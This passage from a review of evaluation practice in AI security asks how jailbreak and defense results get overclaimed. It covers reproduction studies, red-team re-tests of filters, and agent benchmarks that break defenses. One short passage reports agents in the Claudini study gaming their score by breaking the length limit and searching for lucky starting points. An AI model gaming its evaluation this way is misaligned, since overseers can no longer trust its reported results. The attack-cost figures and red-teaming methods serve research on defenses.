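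On average, the new success rates were 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual results ranged from 16 points lower to 20 points higher, and the average difference, ignoring direction, was 5.7 points. If most authors had reported lucky runs, most of the new rates should have been lower, but about half were higher.

The procedure slightly favored agreement with the published results. When a rebuilt jailbreak scored more than 10 points below its published rate, the agents got another chance to repair it, but not when it scored too high. Without the extra repairs, the average would probably have been only a point or two below the published rates.

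Jailbreak Foundry is good evidence against careless or selective reporting of attack results, but it provides little evidence about whether the successes were real, because the same judge will usually repeat the same mistakes. The numbers in defense papers can also reproduce well under the original test. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced ME-Net's main results before a better attack showed that they were much too high.

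Fang and colleagues also ran all 30 jailbreaks on ten models with a single judge, and success rates varied widely by model. One jailbreak had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o but never succeeded against GPT-5.1. Another succeeded 94% of the time against GPT-5.1, where the average was 29.5%. A high success rate can therefore be accurate for one model but a poor predictor of the rate on another.

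Missing details usually make an attack weaker. For five jailbreaks, the agents averaged a success rate of 86.3% with the original code and 66.5% with only the paper. Defense authors who rebuild an attack from its description may test against a weaker version without knowing it.

### What does "broken" mean?

Researchers who re-test a defense typically call it broken if it fails against an attacker with full knowledge of it, plenty of computing power and many attempts. This test is a poor measure of how many attacks the defense would stop in ordinary use.

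Suppose 1,000 people try to jailbreak a chatbot. 950 copy a known prompt and try it once, and the other 50 keep trying until they succeed. Without a filter, all 1,000 succeed. A filter that blocks 90% of the copied prompts but none of the persistent attackers leaves 145 successes. A re-tester would call the filter broken, although it stopped 855 people.

Nasr and colleagues grant that a filter that fails their test may still stop casual attackers, and Tramèr and colleagues say they do not claim that the techniques they defeated are worthless. Readers who take "broken" to mean "useless" are concluding more than either paper claims.

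But the filter in the example is less useful if one persistent attacker publishes a prompt that works. The other 950 can then copy that prompt, and the filter will stop few of them until someone updates it. The example also treats every success as equally harmful. If the worst harm comes from the most determined people, a filter that stops only casual users does little to prevent it.

A re-test would be more informative if it reported how much extra effort a defense demands of an attacker. Nasr and colleagues did this in part by counting the attempts their search program needed. Someone running a chatbot could use that count to decide whether a filter was worth having, whereas the final success rate mainly shows that the filter was not enough on its own.

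### Does this weaken the case against the defenses?

Unreliable judges give little reason to doubt the main re-tests. The image re-tests needed no judge, and twelve of the thirteen teams in the 2020 study confirmed the attacks on their own defenses. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, including those on Circuit Breakers, where an automatic judge's verdicts would have been easiest to dispute. Zhan and colleagues checked which tools the agent called, and Kim and colleagues needed only to check for the word "purple".

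Loss of quality doesn't make most of the defenses successful either. An agent that sends money to the wrong account has failed, however clumsily it did so. The loss matters more for jailbreak defenses, because a person checking an answer by hand can confirm that it is harmful without knowing how much better the unrestricted model would have done. The 100% success rate against Circuit Breakers therefore shows that the defense failed to prevent harmful answers, but not that attackers got access to the model's full ability.

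Re-tests that use an automatic judge to evaluate jailbreak defenses deserve more doubt, especially if they allow many attempts. A fall from near-perfect protection to almost none is more credible than a modest difference between two defenses, which could come from the judge's errors. The objections about the attacker's resources limit what the re-tests show about everyday protection, but they don't restore the original claims of robustness against a fully informed attacker.

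### Where success and alarm coincide

The two motives usually conflict for a defense author, since a successful defense is reassuring news. But both give an attack author a reason to report a high success rate, because a 95% rate is a win for the author and also a warning about the model. An inflated rate could therefore come from either motive, or from an honest mistake with a bad judge.

Success-seeking gives researchers a reason to publish new results that make attacks look less dangerous, and alarm-seeking does not. Souly and colleagues published such a result when they showed that many jailbreaks produced useless answers, as did Nikolić and colleagues when they measured how much accuracy models lost when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues later reported, more alarmingly, that this loss had nearly disappeared on their strongest model, although their employer would presumably have preferred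 the opposite. All three papers reported something new, whether it made attacks look more or less dangerous, which fits success-seeking better than alarm-seeking. Three papers are too few to show which motive is stronger across the field.

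## Which changes to testing and publishing reduce overclaiming?

To reduce overclaiming about defenses, researchers have written guidelines, checked whether attacks work, paid outsiders to find failures and, more recently, set AI agents to attack defenses automatically. Most changes to what journals and conferences accept are still proposals. Nobody seems to have tested any of these remedies in a controlled trial on defense papers, so the evidence for them is mostly indirect.

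### Written guidelines

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues includes a checklist of common testing errors. The guide lists each error because checking for it would have exposed the flaw in several defenses that later broke.

New papers should cite the corrected results for earlier defenses. If a defense was first reported to have 99% accuracy under attack and a later test found 80%, new papers should report 80%, because "the original result is wrong". Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 79% on CIFAR-10, but a re-test found 30%. If papers keep citing the 79%, a new defense that really keeps 50% looks like a failure, which gives honest authors a reason to look for a weaker test.

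This rule works only if somebody keeps track of the re-tested figures. RobustBench does this for many image classifiers. A similar list would be harder to keep for language-model defenses, because their results depend so much on the model and the attacker's budget.

The guide also recommends that authors release their code and trained models. According to its footnotes, the 2018 re-test team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. But released code often doesn't run. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried to run defenses from 211 papers with public code and succeeded with only 46. Most of the others relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

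Adaptive testing went from rare to nearly universal between 2017 and 2020. The guide may have contributed, though the trend began before it came out. All thirteen defenses in the 2020 re-test still failed, so advice seems to have changed which tests authors ran more than how well they ran them.

### How a checklist became a target

Carlini and colleagues called their list "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expected that a useless defense could satisfy every item, and they noted that adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, did not satisfy them all.

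A shorter checklist shows what can go wrong. In their 2018 re-test, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described five signs that a defense is hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attacker who can't see inside the model does better than one who can.
- The attack sometimes fails even when it may change the picture without limit.
- Random changes produce hostile images where the attack finds none.
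- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

None of this should happen if the attack works properly, because an attacker with more power should do at least as well, so any one of these signs shows a problem with the test. Their absence is much weaker evidence that the test is sound, and the 2018 paper warned that the list might not cover every case. Authors began to treat it as proof anyway. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so.

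Popovic and colleagues' counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how much to add. According to its original paper, the defense showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained their own versions on ImageNet and ran a ten-step attack in two ways. The ordinary attack used one random draw of the noise at each step, and the other averaged the gradient over several draws. The table gives accuracy under attack for one version of the defense on two networks.

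| Network | Pixel limit (of 255) | Without noise | With noise, ordinary attack | With noise, averaged attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S | 2 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S | 4 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to add nearly 10 points in the second row but actually subtracted more than 6. It helped against the ordinary attack but hurt against the averaged one in all 16 tested combinations of network, limit and noise type.

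The defense probably passed the five checks because the noise weakened the attack without stopping it. More steps and larger changes still helped the attack, so the checks found nothing unusual. Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the finding that the defense passed, and did not report the five checks on their own models. The 2018 paper that listed the five signs had already used the averaged attack to break other randomized defenses, so authors who cited the list had a better test in the same paper.

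Adding the averaged attack to the checklist would catch this defense. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding it, but they accept that the checklist would still miss some hidden gradients.

### Testing the attack

A failed attack is no evidence that a defense works if the same attack would also fail on an unprotected model. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise researchers to try any new attack on a defense known to be broken, or on a model built to be weak.

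They also suggest checking the attack by letting it make very large changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may move by 0.5, the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat gray. The classifier has to give all these pictures the same label, so with ten equally common classes it gets 10% right. If the measured accuracy at this limit is 30%, the attack is faulty.

Another check is to double the number of attack steps and see whether accuracy falls. That would have caught the defense in the 2020 re-test that kept losing accuracy as the re-testers added steps.

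*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* made a standard procedure of testing attacks on a deliberately weak model. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen broken defenses failed this test, which is some of the best evidence for any remedy because it comes from real failures. *Indicators of Attack Failure* instead proposed measurements that flag common faults while an attack runs.

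Both methods can show that an attack is bad, but not that it is good enough. The planted weakness may be easier to find than the real one. Authors also have to run the check and act on a bad result, which adds work and may leave them without a paper.

### Letting outsiders try

Outside testers have a reason to find failures, especially if someone pays them for each one. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge for Constitutional Classifiers found a universal jailbreak, and people in the competition run for the Nasr re-test found attacks that a search program had missed.

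Outsiders can also compare several companies' products under the same conditions, so that no developer chooses its own test. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models against high-risk misuse. Breaking the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cost less than $300 each, and $24 in the area where Grok was weakest. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

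The cost of breaking a model is often more useful to report than the attack success rate, because it shows readers how much money an attacker would need. But this figure is only an upper limit, since an attacker with a better method could spend less. If the model withstood the attacks, the cost of breaking it is unknown, and the result means little unless the testers also report how much they spent trying.

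FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack for which a defense already exists. If so, these two companies needed a reason to use existing defenses more than they needed new ones, and a public ranking may provide that reason.

The main drawback is the expense. Few academic defenses will ever attract prize money and hundreds of attackers, as the Nasr re-test did.

### Re-testing by AI agents

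AI agents could greatly reduce the human work needed to re-test defenses. Carlini, Rando and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents break image defenses without human help. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 51 published defenses with working implementations, then added 24 defenses from a self-study course, whose code is much tidier.

The agent receives the defense's code, a limit on pixel changes and 1,000 pictures, and must return altered versions of them. The attack succeeds if the defense's accuracy falls below half its level on the unaltered pictures. The task has four stages: get the defended model running, make its gradient usable, try a one-step attack, and extend it to many steps.

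In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defenses, breaking 11 of the 51. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before it could begin to attack, because it didn't get 20 of the defended models running and didn't get a usable gradient for another 9. It carried out a one-step attack on 13 of the remaining 22. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

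Tidy code made defenses much easier to break. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 course defenses (75%), which had tidy code, but only about 13% of the published ones.

The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports better results. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses and 79% of the course defenses, and the best combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents would probably score higher. Even a perfect agent might not reach 100%, because some of the defenses may work.

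The benchmark's results aren't conclusive for individual papers. Carlini, Rando and colleagues warn that they may have used poor settings or simplified versions of some defenses. But the attacks in the first version cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

Agents can also improve the attack programs themselves. For *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents a library of 33 published attacks on language models and asked for better ones that used no more computing power. They then compared the results on new cases:

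| Target | Best published attack | Best attack written by an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A safety filter released by OpenAI | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta SecAlign, 70 billion parameters | 82%, after automatic tuning | 100% |

The second result is more impressive because the agents had developed that attack on other models and for a different task. But it covers only 50 cases, and such attacks need access to the model's internal values, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. The agents mostly recombined published ideas, and they did far worse without the library.

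Some agents also cheated. In one run, an agent that had stopped making real progress exceeded the length limit for the attack text and searched for random starting points that happened to score well. Its score improved on the case it was practicing on but not on new ones. Automated testers can therefore overclaim too, so people need to check their results on cases the agents haven't seen.

*Claudini* argues that a defense can't credibly be called robust if it fails against such agents, and that surviving their attacks should be the minimum for any new defense. That standard is reasonable as long as it remains a minimum. People outperformed the search program in the Nasr re-test, and a defense that resists one kind of agent may still be broken by a person or a later agent.

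### Would cheap re-tests change what authors do?

When a test is cheap, authors can no longer excuse skipping it by saying that a proper attack takes too long or needs rare expertise. Others are also more likely to expose a flawed defense. If anyone can re-test a new defense for a few dollars, its authors should expect somebody to do so within days, so they have good reason to run the test first. Cheap tests don't solve the publishing problem, though, because authors who break their own defense still have nothing to publish.

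A conference could go further and run an agent on every submission. Expert reviewers are already scarce, and Lee cites figures showing that ICLR submissions rose from about 7,000 in 2024 to nearly 20,000 in 2026. An automatic attack would give reviewers some evidence even if they couldn't judge the authors' test. Conferences would probably have to require code that runs with one command, as the 2019 guide recommends, because so many of the agents' failures came from trouble getting the code to work.

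The benefit depends on how many weak defenses the agent catches. Suppose again that 5 of every 100 proposed defenses are robust and that 57 of the others also pass a weak test, so 5 of the 62 published defenses (8%) are robust. An agent that rejected 37% of the weak ones, the best rate on published defenses in AutoAdvExBench, would raise this share only to 12%, while one that rejected 90% would raise it to 47%. Agents may be able to catch more than 37% of weak defenses, because the benchmark figure is a share of all its defenses, including any that work.

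Authors might also learn to pass the test with weak defenses. If the agent breaks a weak defense 90% of the time, an author who tries ten weak variants has a 65% chance that at least one survives, and could submit that one in good faith. If it survived by luck, two fresh runs by the conference would catch it 99% of the time. More runs won't help if the author has found a trick that reliably confuses the agent. In that case, the conference needs a different attacker.

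Making defenses easy to re-test would probably improve authors' behavior if someone else ran the final test. If re-testing were voluntary, it would mainly help researchers who already wanted to know whether their defense worked.

### Narrower claims

Conferences could also stop rewarding sweeping claims. Carlini blamed some of the bad papers on that incentive. A claim with an exact threat model is easier to check. "On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) says that claims without one are often either impossible or trivial to refute.

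But authors can narrow a claim until it covers only attacks their defense happens to stop. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested some detectors against an attacker who didn't know about them, only to show that several failed even then. According to Carlini and colleagues, the two now regret not making this purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper to justify testing against such a weak attacker. A narrow claim is useful only if it describes an attacker someone might face, or a worst case that matters for some other reason.

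Some papers already make narrower claims, as the CaMeL paper does. Narrower claims make it easier to tell what would count as a failure, but there is no good evidence yet that reviewers have become more willing to accept such papers.

### Publishing failures

If authors could publish a defense that failed, they would lose less by testing it properly. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of negative result. The first is a failure of an existing method, which is what papers that break defenses report. The second is a new method that doesn't beat the old ones. Researchers publish the first kind more often, but those who break their own new defense need somewhere to publish the second.

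Machine learning has several venues for negative results. The workshop I Can't Believe It's Not Better was still running in 2023, and another workshop covers language processing. An online journal had been largely inactive in recent years. Karl and colleagues give no evidence that any of these venues made ordinary papers more accurate.

A venue can't help if researchers never write up their failures. Lee cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, which found that researchers never wrote up about two thirds of their null results. They may be especially reluctant to write about a failed defense, because they have to explain both the defense and the attack that beat it. Yet such a paper could save other teams months of work on the same idea. Lee argues that reports of failures have become more valuable because language models can search a huge number of them for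 one that matters to a new project.

### Registered reports

Journals accept registered reports before anyone knows the results. In psychology, 44% of these reports had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. This gap is the most direct evidence, though imperfect, that publishing rules affect how often researchers report success.

Pre-registration, in which researchers record their plan before an experiment, has hardly been tested in machine learning. Karl and colleagues write that it "has not caught on" there despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it. They suspect this is because the field moves too fast and researchers want to stay flexible.

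Researchers testing a defense can't write down the whole attack in advance, because a good adaptive attack changes after each failed attempt. They could instead register the threat model, the time and computing power they will use for attacks, and the accuracy below which they will call the defense a failure. The journal could also name an outside attacker before the work starts. A thorough attack would then no longer put publication at risk, as it does under the present rules.

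### The Alignment Journal

AI safety researchers are also starting their own journal, the Alignment Journal. It announced in 2026 that it was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. In its rules, the journal asks for more negative results, including refutations of published work and counterexamples to claimed guarantees.

Two of the alignment journal's policies address how papers present their results. Serious caveats must appear as prominently as they deserve, for example in the abstract. The organizers also plan to pay reviewers and have them write their own abstract, according to *An alignment journal features and policies*. If the authors haven't shared the code or data needed to reproduce the work, the reviewers' abstract should warn readers. Someone with no stake in the result would then write part of what most readers see first.

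However, the journal will do little for most defense research because it focuses on theory. It plans to reject without review any "attack and defense results that do not engage with theory", along with most benchmark papers. That would probably exclude many of the re-tested defenses and some of the re-tests. Conferences that publish such papers could adopt the rule about caveats now.
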